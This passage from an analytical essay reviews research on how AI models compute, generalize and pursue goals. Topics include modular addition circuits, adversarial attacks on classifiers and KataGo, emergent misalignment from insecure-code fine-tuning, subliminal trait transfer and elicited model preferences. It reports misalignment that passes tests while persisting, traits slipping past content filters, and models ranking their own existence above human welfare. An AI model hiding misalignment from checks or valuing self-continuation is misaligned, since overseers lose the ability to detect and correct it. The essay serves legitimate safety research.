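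Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. The network's activations rise and fall in regular waves at these frequencies. Of the 512 neurons in its main processing layer, 433 closely follow a simple formula with a single frequency, and replacing those neurons with the formula did not affect accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse. Removing everything else, which was mostly noise, reduced its error measure by 70 percent. Few explanations of a neural network have passed such thorough tests, though this network was tiny and did only one task.

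Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorized them, so it got those pairs right but did badly on the rest. The circular method developed gradually, and after about 10,000 passes through the data, the network got nearly all the unseen pairs right too. Memorization and the circular method gave the same answers on the training pairs, but only the circular method generalized to the others. The algorithm, which uses sines and cosines, is alien, but it generalizes as a person who knew the rule would.

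Other networks solve the same problem differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings produced different circuits. The basic finding has held up, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) takes the circular representation as established and examines how training produces it.

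### Addition in language models

Language models seem to use a related method for ordinary addition, although nobody designed them to. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three mid-sized models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama-3.1-8B 98 percent. The models represent a number by its position along a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 2 numbers distinguishes odd from even, and the one that repeats every 10 gives the last digit. Combining a circle with a line gives a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

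Kantamneni and Tegmark examined GPT-J most closely. In that model, some components copy the helices for both numbers to the end of the question. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in an idealized helix for one of the numbers instead of the real activations. At the best layer, this had about 86 percent of the effect of patching in the real activations.

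This account is less complete than the one for the small network. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into a third, though they suspect it uses trigonometric formulas like the one above. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm. Both accounts could be partly right, since a model might use several methods at once.

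The circles in language models are also less strange than those in the small network. The small network uses frequencies such as 41 and 52, which mean nothing to people, while the language models use periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit decimal notation. The language models have probably picked up this human way of writing numbers and process it in an unusual way.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) extends this to questions that don't look like arithmetic. It found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked "what month is six months after August?", it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does the addition on the number circles. The model also represents the twelve months as points on a circle, so one might have expected it to move halfway around that circle instead. Goodfire, the company where much of the team works, gives a worked example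 in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. There, 6 + 8 comes to 0 on the circle of 2, 4 on the circle of 5 and 4 on the circle of 10, which are the remainders when 14 is divided by 2, 5 and 10. Goodfire writes that using a set of circles "probably seems like an alien solution", but points out that the technique is common in mathematics.

Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching. Copying the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months usually made the model answer February. Copying those from the August question into a sum made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, perhaps because it does not keep track of hundreds when it deals with months. They found 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in one layer, that perform much of the computation. Deleting them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, whereas deleting all the other neurons of that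 kind in the layer reduced it only to 86 percent.

Patching also showed that when the model gave the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October", it had still computed the correct sum (here, 30) in 63 percent of the tests. These errors seem to arise when it converts the sum back into a month.

The circle of months shows that one cannot safely infer a procedure from a representation. Llama represented the months in a circle, and a similarity measure could have detected it, but the model did not use the circle to do the addition. One could also reasonably describe the same computation as humanlike or alien, depending on how closely one examines it. Llama numbers the months, adds and converts back, as many people would. But it adds, say, 6 and 8 by working out the answer separately on circles of 2, 5 and 10, which nobody does.

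*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to think the explanation is incomplete. The researchers trained Llama to make its number circles neater, without training it on the answers. On a harder set of questions, with gaps of up to 95 months, its accuracy rose from 36.3 to 73.3 percent, about as much as with ordinary training on the answers, which suggests that the circles matter. But when they patched the neater circles into the original model, its accuracy reached only 37.3 percent, so the training must have changed something else the model needs. They recovered most of the improvement only when they patched in the 16 directions of activity that had changed most.

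### A wrong account of a right answer

Unlike the small network, a language model can describe how it got an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared such a description from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, with the computation that produced the answer. They built a substitute network with components that are easier to interpret, traced how the components affected one another, and tested the results by intervening on the original model.

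To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths at once. One path estimates the answer by adding roughly 36 to roughly 60, and gets a total near 92. The other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Many people have also memorized that 6 and 9 make 15, but they write down the 5 and carry the 1, while the model doesn't need to carry because it has the estimate.

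When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They also traced the computation for this longer conversation and found the same two paths.

They also found that the component for 6 and 9 was active in text that didn't ask for a sum. One case was when the model predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year depends on the volume number and when the journal began. When they replaced the component with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So the component affects the last digit, and the model uses it for more than explicit arithmetic problems.

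Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights until it got sums right, which produced the two paths. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, where people carry the 1. Nothing in this process required its explanation to match its computation. The model described a valid way to add 36 and 59 that it hadn't used, but it need not have been trying to deceive anyone.

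Christiano raised a similar difficulty about training a system to report what it knows, since it may learn to report what a person would say instead. The gap also exists in people, who can learn rules they cannot state. But someone who says they carried the 1 has usually done so deliberately and can remember doing it, so the same words from a model are weaker evidence that it did.

Lindsey and colleagues also found procedures in the same model that look more familiar. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first identifies Texas and then Austin. When they replaced its representation of Texas with one of California, it answered Sacramento. It also seems to associate Dallas with Austin more directly, alongside the two steps. When it writes a rhyming couplet, it often picks possible last words for the second line before starting that line, as a human poet might.

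These examples are evidence that language models sometimes reason as people do, but they are not a fair sample. The researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases captured only a small part of the mechanism. Like probes, the method is better at finding procedures that people already understand, so the prompts where it failed may involve the strangest procedures, or only ordinary reasoning that the tools could not detect.

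### Matching human answers

Another approach is to compare a model's behaviour with people's in detail. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, used a task in which people work out the meaning of a made-up word such as "wudsy". They see small sets of shapes that vary in size and colour, guess which ones are wudsy, and then learn the right answers. The rule might be "circle or blue", or it might depend on the other shapes in the set, as with "the only blue object". The researchers took human answers for 112 rules, with about 75 objects per rule, from an earlier study and gave language models the same objects described in words.

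The first experiment tested whether any language model could do the task. On the last quarter of the objects, Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, got 84 percent right, about the same as people, and GPT-4 got 81 percent.

In the second experiment, GPT-4 stated its rule before sorting each new set. For the simpler rules, 96.3 percent of its labels agreed with the rule it had stated, but only 44.1 percent of its final rules were equivalent to the true one. When the true rule depended on the other shapes, none of its final rules were equivalent to it. For example, when the true rule was "larger than a blue object", GPT-4 gave "large and (blue or yellow)", which fitted 78 percent of the labels it had seen.

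The third experiment compared Gemma-7B's answers with people's, object by object, including mistakes. The researchers adjusted Gemma to match human answers on some examples and tested it on other examples of the same rules. It explained 84.8 percent of the variation in people's answers, more than the best earlier model, a program that builds rules out of logical operators and estimates each rule's probability. When they instead adjusted Gemma to give correct answers, it became more accurate but explained only 57.6 percent, so the close match was not just a result of learning the rules.

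In the fourth experiment, they left 20 rules out of the adjustment to check whether Gemma had learned a separate trick for each rule. Gemma matched people on those 20 about as well as a version trained on them, but many of the 20 shared parts with rules it had seen. The adjustment made almost no difference on two rules about which colour was in the majority or minority, an idea that appeared in none of the other rules.

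Loo and colleagues conclude that the adjusted model probably performs computations similar to people's. Shared errors are better evidence for this than shared accuracy, but the researchers had trained the model to reproduce human answers, including their mistakes. Before that training, it matched people considerably less well. The experiments also did not examine the model's internal steps.

Researchers also do not know what procedure people use. The logical program fits people's answers fairly well too, yet it finds short rules where GPT-4 combines many features. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that learners with similar accuracy may solve the task in different ways, and suggest that people's rules might be more like GPT-4's than psychologists had assumed. This hypothesis is useful, but a close fit cannot confirm it while quite different procedures predict much the same answers.

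The high agreement between GPT-4's stated rules and its labels does not establish whether it used those rules to choose the labels. Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 would pass the same test, because carrying the 1 also gives 95, although Claude used a different method. GPT-4 stated its rule before labeling, so the rule may have influenced the labels, whereas Claude explained an answer it had already given. Researchers could test whether a stated rule affects the labels by changing the rule and checking whether the labels change too.

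### Strange methods and intended results

The modular addition network does what its designers wanted, though they did not choose its method of using sines and cosines to add on a circle. That method gives us no reason to think the network has goals, let alone bad ones. Since an alien algorithm can compute the intended function, finding one is not evidence of an unintended goal. To infer such a goal, we would need another premise, perhaps that unfamiliar procedures tend to go wrong in new situations, and the modular addition network is a counterexample to any general rule of that kind.

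Item 32, on imitating human words, is the only premise in Yudkowsky's list that needs alien algorithms. Claude's arithmetic gives it a little support, since the model learned the words for carrying without using the method. But adding two-digit numbers is very different from the kind of thinking he has in mind, and the Dallas example is evidence against the premise.

The mismatch matters more for oversight. Suppose a model recommends a supplier and says it chose the cheapest, when it actually favoured a familiar name. If the familiar supplier is also the cheapest, neither the recommendation nor the explanation will look wrong. The developers could change the prices and names to see which affects the choice, or intervene on the model's activations. They should not rely on the explanation alone, even if the model is not being deceptive.

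## Evidence from unusual inputs and narrow retraining

The network that added on a circle used an alien algorithm but still got new sums right. Researchers can test how a system generalizes even when they don't understand its algorithm. For example, they can give it inputs unlike anything in its training, or retrain it on something narrow and see what else changes.

### Pictures that look mislabelled

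An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a system fail. Typically, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for people to notice, and a classifier that had labeled it a dog now labels it a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that classifiers rely on real patterns in photographs that people don't notice, and that attackers change those patterns. Many researchers had treated such failures as statistical flukes.

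They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each picture x. Let y be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, meaning that f(x) correlates with the correct label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to each picture.

Suppose a classifier uses two measurements to tell dogs from cats. Ear shape is 2 for a typical dog and −2 for a typical cat, and a faint texture is 0.1 for the dog and −0.1 for the cat. The texture is very reliable in ordinary photographs, so the classifier multiplies it by 50 before adding the two. A typical dog scores 2 + 5 = 7. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.2 lowers the ear shape only to 1.8, but changes the texture from 0.1 to −0.1. The total is now 1.8 − 5 = −3.2, and the classifier labels the dog a cat.

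To show that real classifiers depend on such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each picture in a training set until an ordinary classifier put it in a different category, then relabelled it with that category. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog to a person. They chose the new categories at random in one version of the set and by a fixed rule in another, such as relabelling all dogs as cats and all cats as ships. They trained new classifiers on these sets and tested them on normal pictures with correct labels.

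| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so random guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time. The most striking result is in the last row, where everything a person can see in the training pictures points to the wrong answer. A person who learned from them would presumably call every normal dog a cat. The classifiers often labeled normal dogs correctly because they had learned the faint patterns instead.

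This comes close to the ideal test of alien generalization. It also suggests an alien representation, since the classifiers use distinctions that people don't make. Yet the classifiers give the results their developers wanted on normal photographs.

More than one kind of network can learn these patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds on the set with the fixed rule. The kinds that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original classifier's adversarial examples, presumably because they pick up similar patterns. So different networks can learn similar patterns that people miss, which is the possibility Pierucci and colleagues raised about comparisons between networks.

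Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, constructed some that don't exploit useful features, and a new classifier trained on them learns nothing that generalizes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots specific to one set of weights. Such bugs are malfunctions that reveal little about how the network interprets its inputs.

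### Current vision models

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the classifier while they train it and teach it the right answers to the altered pictures. This helps, but does not protect the classifier enough. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 186 classifiers with such defences. The 30 that work on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had an average accuracy of 73.1 percent on unaltered pictures and 46.7 percent under attack, even though the attacker could change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, by about 8.5 points compared with the same kinds of network without it.

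Vision models become more robust only slowly as they and their training data grow. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models with six kinds of disturbance, including masks, corrupted images and changes of style. Ten times as much training data reduced the rate of successful attacks by 3.2 percent on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4 percent. Longer reasoning does not solve the problem either. In an experiment from *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled altered pictures using another model's descriptions. When a description was badly wrong, reasoning about it at length still led to a wrong label. More reasoning did help if the model that looked at the picture was already somewhat robust.

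A classifier that resists attack might still have oddly placed boundaries between categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. They searched for inputs to an image generator that produced images two classifiers confidently labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such images, with ten judging each image.

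The classifiers predicted individual people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent, while the majority choice of the other participants was right about 86 percent of the time. The classifiers' scores are partly an artefact of the test design. Each person chose between the answers of two classifiers that disagreed, and so always agreed with exactly one of them, which means the pair averaged 50 percent whatever the person picked. The result shows only that none of the four classifiers was noticeably more humanlike than the rest.

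A better comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. So these classifiers share a good deal with people, but differ from them clearly more than people differ from one another. But the gap is probably much smaller on ordinary photographs, because Reznik and colleagues chose images on which robust classifiers disagree.

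### A weak player that beats a strong program

Unusual inputs in the board game Go are more natural than small changes to pixels, because an attacker can use only legal moves. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves in those games. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule to prevent this and repeated the training. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring.

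This attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo made ten million search visits to possible positions before each move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware. Yet the attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

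One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned the trick. Without help from a computer, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would make a human professional almost certain to win against anyone. Others have since beaten several other top programs the same way.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then almost stopped winning. But after further training against the improved KataGo, it won 47 percent of games using a slightly different ring.

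Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- *Known positions.* KataGo kept training on ring positions, and its developers added examples from the newer attacks. A new attacker with a larger ring still won 56 percent of games against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo searched heavily.
- *An arms race.* Over nine rounds, the researchers trained an attacker, trained KataGo to resist it, and trained the next attacker. The final KataGo beat nearly all the earlier attackers. A fresh attacker, with less than 5 percent of the final KataGo's training compute, then won 81 percent of its games at a moderate search setting.
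- *A different kind of network.* They replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. Ring attacks beat it too.

They also found an attack with no ring at all, in which KataGo keeps giving away two stones for no good reason.

People handle the various rings easily, but KataGo seems to learn each variant separately. It had no reason to build such rings in games against itself, but after nine rounds of practice, unfamiliarity no longer explains its losses. A novice needs only one explanation to handle all the variants, so KataGo's generalization can reasonably be called alien. However, KataGo loses to amateurs because it lacks an ordinary human concept, whereas AlphaZero surprised grandmasters with ideas they didn't have.

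The exploit also complicates items 21 and 22 of Yudkowsky's list, where he argues that abilities carry over to new conditions better than good behaviour does. KataGo's ability failed in the strange positions, but nothing suggests that it had stopped aiming to win. One program in one game can't refute a general claim about very capable systems, but it shows that a system can win almost every normal game and still have large gaps in competence. Yudkowsky's phrase "reality hits back" applies only to situations a system has encountered, and KataGo had hardly encountered these positions.

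### From insecure code to praising dictators

Attackers look for inputs that make a fixed system fail. In narrow retraining, researchers change the system, usually by fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further on new examples), and then ask it ordinary questions.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The models then sometimes gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight questions the team had selected, but in 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

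Another model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish, which might otherwise be counted as misaligned.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which they kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for vulnerable code to use in a security course. Models trained on this version mostly stayed well behaved. If writing bad code had damaged the models in some general way, both versions should have done similar harm. The harm seemed to depend on what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

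### The persona account

A persona is a character, such as the helpful assistant, that a language model produces and that people can describe in psychological terms. A model has to represent many kinds of character to predict text by many kinds of writer. According to the persona account, fine-tuning on insecure code makes the model more likely to play a character who would write such code for an unsuspecting user, and who has other bad habits too. On this account, the training doesn't teach the model a new and alien kind of badness. In a talk in December 2025, Joe Carlsmith imagined the model asking what kind of person would generate bad code. He found the result weird, but shaped by human concepts. The same idea underlies a broader theory, the persona selection model.

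Nadaf contrasts this account with a more mundane one. Training may simply change the weights that help with the narrow task, some of which also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. The broad misalignment would then be a side effect and would not come from the model adopting a character.

Several experiments favour the persona account. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model before and after fine-tuning on bad data. They found features for misaligned characters, including one they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made a model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment.

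Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did something similar with four openly available models. Fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Strengthening single features in well-behaved models made up to 62 percent of answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and kept finding stories about villains, domination and agents who do harm. If this is right, the bad behaviour comes from human writing.

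Nadaf looked for the persona before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same reply twice, with an introduction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless the first time and careful the second. Because the reply didn't change, any difference in the activations had to come from how the model represented the speaker. He repeated this in four subjects, and the differences lay in similar directions in all four. Their overlap was 0.51, compared with about 0.0008 for random directions.

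He then removed those directions from the model's activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the untouched model produced up to 45.4 percent misaligned answers. Spreading the same amount of bad data over four subjects also caused more misalignment than the separate effects added together could explain. This fits the persona account, because someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be generally bad than someone who gives it on one.

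However, the removal test is weaker than it looks. Removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have prevented the training from having any effect, rather than limiting the effect to the narrow subject. All the measurements also come from one model.

Another series of experiments doesn't rely on malicious data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if in the nineteenth century, naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. They also trained a model on 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner. No single fact was harmful or identified him, but the model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned.

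In a third experiment, the researchers trained a model on the goals of the good Terminator from the second Terminator film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the machine in the first film, the opposite of what they had taught it. One detail of the context abruptly changed the model's behaviour, but the change followed a connection from human culture that anyone who knew the films could recognise.

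### How solid the findings are

Researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment many times by retraining models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other data. They disagree about its causes and how stable it is.

When Nadaf repeated the comparison between insecure code and the same code for teaching, the expected difference didn't appear in the models' answers. The versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the teaching version 4.5 to 8.0 percent. He did find a small difference in the expected direction at the first training step, before either model had changed. The rates may have been too low to show an effect in the answers, but the missing difference is a problem for the persona account because this comparison is its most direct behavioural evidence.

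In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data, then asked the resulting versions about themselves. Some versions that gave harmful answers described themselves as misaligned, as a consistent villain might, while others identified themselves as aligned AI systems. A single villain persona therefore can't explain every case, and asking a model about its character is an unreliable test. The results don't rule out a persona, since plenty of people do harm while thinking well of themselves.

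How quickly the behaviour goes away is also uncertain. The OpenAI researchers reported that a small amount of harmless training, even on unrelated subjects, could undo the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the same rapid recovery but traced most of it to response lengths in the training data. When those lengths were evened out, models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. The paper calls the phenomenon considerably more brittle than earlier work implied.

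The way misalignment is measured adds to the uncertainty. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites research in which misalignment rates changed substantially when different judges scored the same answers or when the threshold changed. The usual score also can't show whether a model has become malicious or worse at everything.

Two further results suggest that the direction of the change depends on what was already in the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning, and could predict from them which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes Soligo and colleagues' finding that training on different narrow subjects pushes a model in nearly the same internal direction. In a later paper, they argue that a model learns to be bad in general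 because training finds that change more easily than one that makes it bad only about, say, medicine.

On balance, the persona account is the best available explanation of the main pattern, but it describes a tendency and doesn't reliably predict what a given model will do after particular training.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Subliminal learning is much harder to explain by human associations. In the basic experiment, Cloud and colleagues (2025) give a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love cats" and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard anything that isn't a number and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes becomes much more likely to name cats.

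Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its number output depends on 2a + b, and its liking for cats is a. Training the teacher to like cats raises a to 1, which changes its number output from 0 to 2. The student is then trained only to match that output. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so a moves twice as far as b, and the student ends up with a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. It has acquired four fifths of the teacher's liking for cats, although nothing in its training mentioned them. If the student's numbers had depended only on b, it could have matched the teacher's numbers without acquiring any liking for cats.

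The example shows why a shared starting point should matter. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested whether it is necessary by varying what teacher and student had in common, using small language models. A run counted as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs | Largest gain |
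|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

A trait can pass between models that share neither starting weights nor design, but the effect is usually tiny unless the two are the same model. In OLMo, a second family of models, sharing only the starting weights gave no clear advantage over sharing only the pretraining data.

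Much of the signal can lie in a slight preference for certain numbers. Tang and colleagues counted how often the biased teacher used each number, then wrote new lists with the same frequencies but in random order. In the model family in the table's first three rows, these lists still carried 40 to 92 percent of the effect. In OLMo they carried 5 to 36 percent. A person could detect this preference by counting carefully, but would not know that it had anything to do with animals.

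Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more dismissive of the effect in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. They found that the effect was strongest when the addition was of medium size, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the introductory text. One student named the wolf in 8.9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4 percent of its answers when it saw the same introduction as in training, but in only 12.9 percent when there was no introduction.

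However, Tang and colleagues did get the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model. Calling it an "artifact" therefore seems too strong, though it does seem fragile. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also confirmed the effect, but it was much stronger for some traits than for others and almost absent in one of the models.

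Where subliminal learning does occur, it can transmit more than a preference for an animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits tend to transfer together, so familiar associations play some role even here. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent after it trained on unrelated data from a teacher model that had learned to count them. Another student partly learned to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights. No character in human writing has that skill, and none of the instructions the researchers tried could produce it to the same degree. A persona therefore can't fully explain how the effects of training spread, and some of what passes between models is alien in content as well as in mechanism.

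*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed traits along chains of models in which each student becomes the next teacher. If a trait reached the first student, it usually faded slowly down the chain. This matters because developers often train models on text from other models. Even if they filter that text for bad content, they may miss a bad trait, because the filter checks what the text means and the signal carrying the trait has no meaning.

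### Which shifts the experiments reach

In these results, stranger generalization was not consistently more harmful. The mislabelled pictures produced very alien generalization but mostly correct answers, whereas the insecure code produced generalization that makes sense to people but answers that recommend crimes. Subliminal learning can pass on a familiar vice in an alien way, since one of the traits in *Beyond Owls* was cheating at chess. Humanlike generalization helps developers only as far as it lets them predict the effects of their training. A developer who believed the persona account would at least know to check both the subject of the training data and the character it implies.

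The Go experiments bear most directly on item 14 of the 2022 list, where Yudkowsky predicts that training against a simulated takeover would produce only local patches. KataGo's defences were local patches, even though its developers knew what the attack looked like and could generate unlimited examples. The comparison is imperfect because an attacker was searching for gaps the whole time. An AI in ordinary use may never meet such inputs, and Carlsmith's question about whether a system fails on the inputs that matter remains open. But people do search for gaps, and the Go expert needed only some game records to copy the attack a computer had found.

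Narrow retraining gives mixed evidence on the same item. If the OpenAI result about harmless training holds up, good behaviour can spread as broadly as bad behaviour. Yet *Knowingly Wrong* reports that Dubiński and colleagues could hide emergent misalignment without removing it. When they mixed harmless data into the training or added it afterwards, the models passed general tests but were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the original harmful data. This is also a local patch, and a more worrying one, because the usual tests would not have detected the remaining misalignment.

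None of these experiments makes the system more intelligent between training and test. Items 12 and 13 concern that increase in intelligence and the new options and problems that come with it. Attacks on KataGo change its opponent, and fine-tuning changes a model's habits while its abilities stay about the same or get slightly worse. The results can show that a small change in input or training sometimes changes behaviour a lot, but not how much behaviour would change if the system also became much more capable.

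Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful about this kind of research. He points out that evolution never tested how people would behave with contraception before they had it, whereas developers can repeatedly train a model in some way, put it in new situations and see what happens. They could become very good at predicting how models generalize in safe cases before they have to rely on such a prediction in a dangerous one. But he adds that this only works if the model isn't scheming, meaning deliberately behaving well in tests so that its developers mispredict what it will do later. KataGo was not aware of being tested, and the experiments with insecure code give no sign that the models were hiding anything.

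## Evidence from tests and incidents that reveal what models pursue

The retraining experiments changed how models behave, but they did not establish what the models want, if they want anything. The sense concerning goals is the hardest of the four to test. Researchers can record activations, reconstruct steps and compare answers on new inputs, but they have to infer a goal from what a system does, and many different goals could produce the same actions.

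Suppose a coding assistant keeps rewriting a program until it passes every test. It may want to help the user, to get the tests to pass, to win the user's approval or to stay in service. It may also want nothing and just write what a diligent programmer would write. A researcher could try to tell these explanations apart by adding a faulty test that rejects every correct program. An assistant that wants to help should report the fault, while one that wants the tests to pass should break the program to pass it. But an assistant that wants approval will also report the fault if it expects the user to notice a broken program. Each new experiment rules out some explanations but leaves others, because one can always think of another goal that fits everything the assistant has done so far.

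### Forced choices

The simplest approach is to ask models which outcomes they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and required each model to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order, to cancel out any tendency to pick the first option.

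They then checked whether a single ranking could explain a model's choices. Their statistical model gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and predicts how often the language model will choose x over y:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a utility of 1, y has a utility of 0, and each variance is 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

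Utilities fitted to some of GPT-4o's choices correctly predicted 92.0 percent of the others, compared with 50.3 percent for a program that answers at random. More capable models were more consistent. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples. In larger models, probes could predict the utilities from the models' activations, so the ranking has some internal basis.

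Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have acquired value systems, but consistent choices alone are weak evidence of a goal. A program that always chose the option that came first alphabetically would be perfectly consistent without trying to bring anything about. A better test is whether the utilities inferred from a model's choices between two options also predict its answers to open questions. The researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and larger models more often picked the outcome with the highest utility. A small Llama model did so only 36.6 percent of the time.

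The preferences themselves don't look very alien. As models get more capable, their utilities become more alike, and the researchers suspect that overlapping training text is the cause. Larger models also discount delayed rewards in roughly the way people do. In the most disturbing results, some models valued their own existence above human well-being, and lives in some countries above lives in others. Developers wanted neither preference, but selfishness and national bias are familiar in people.

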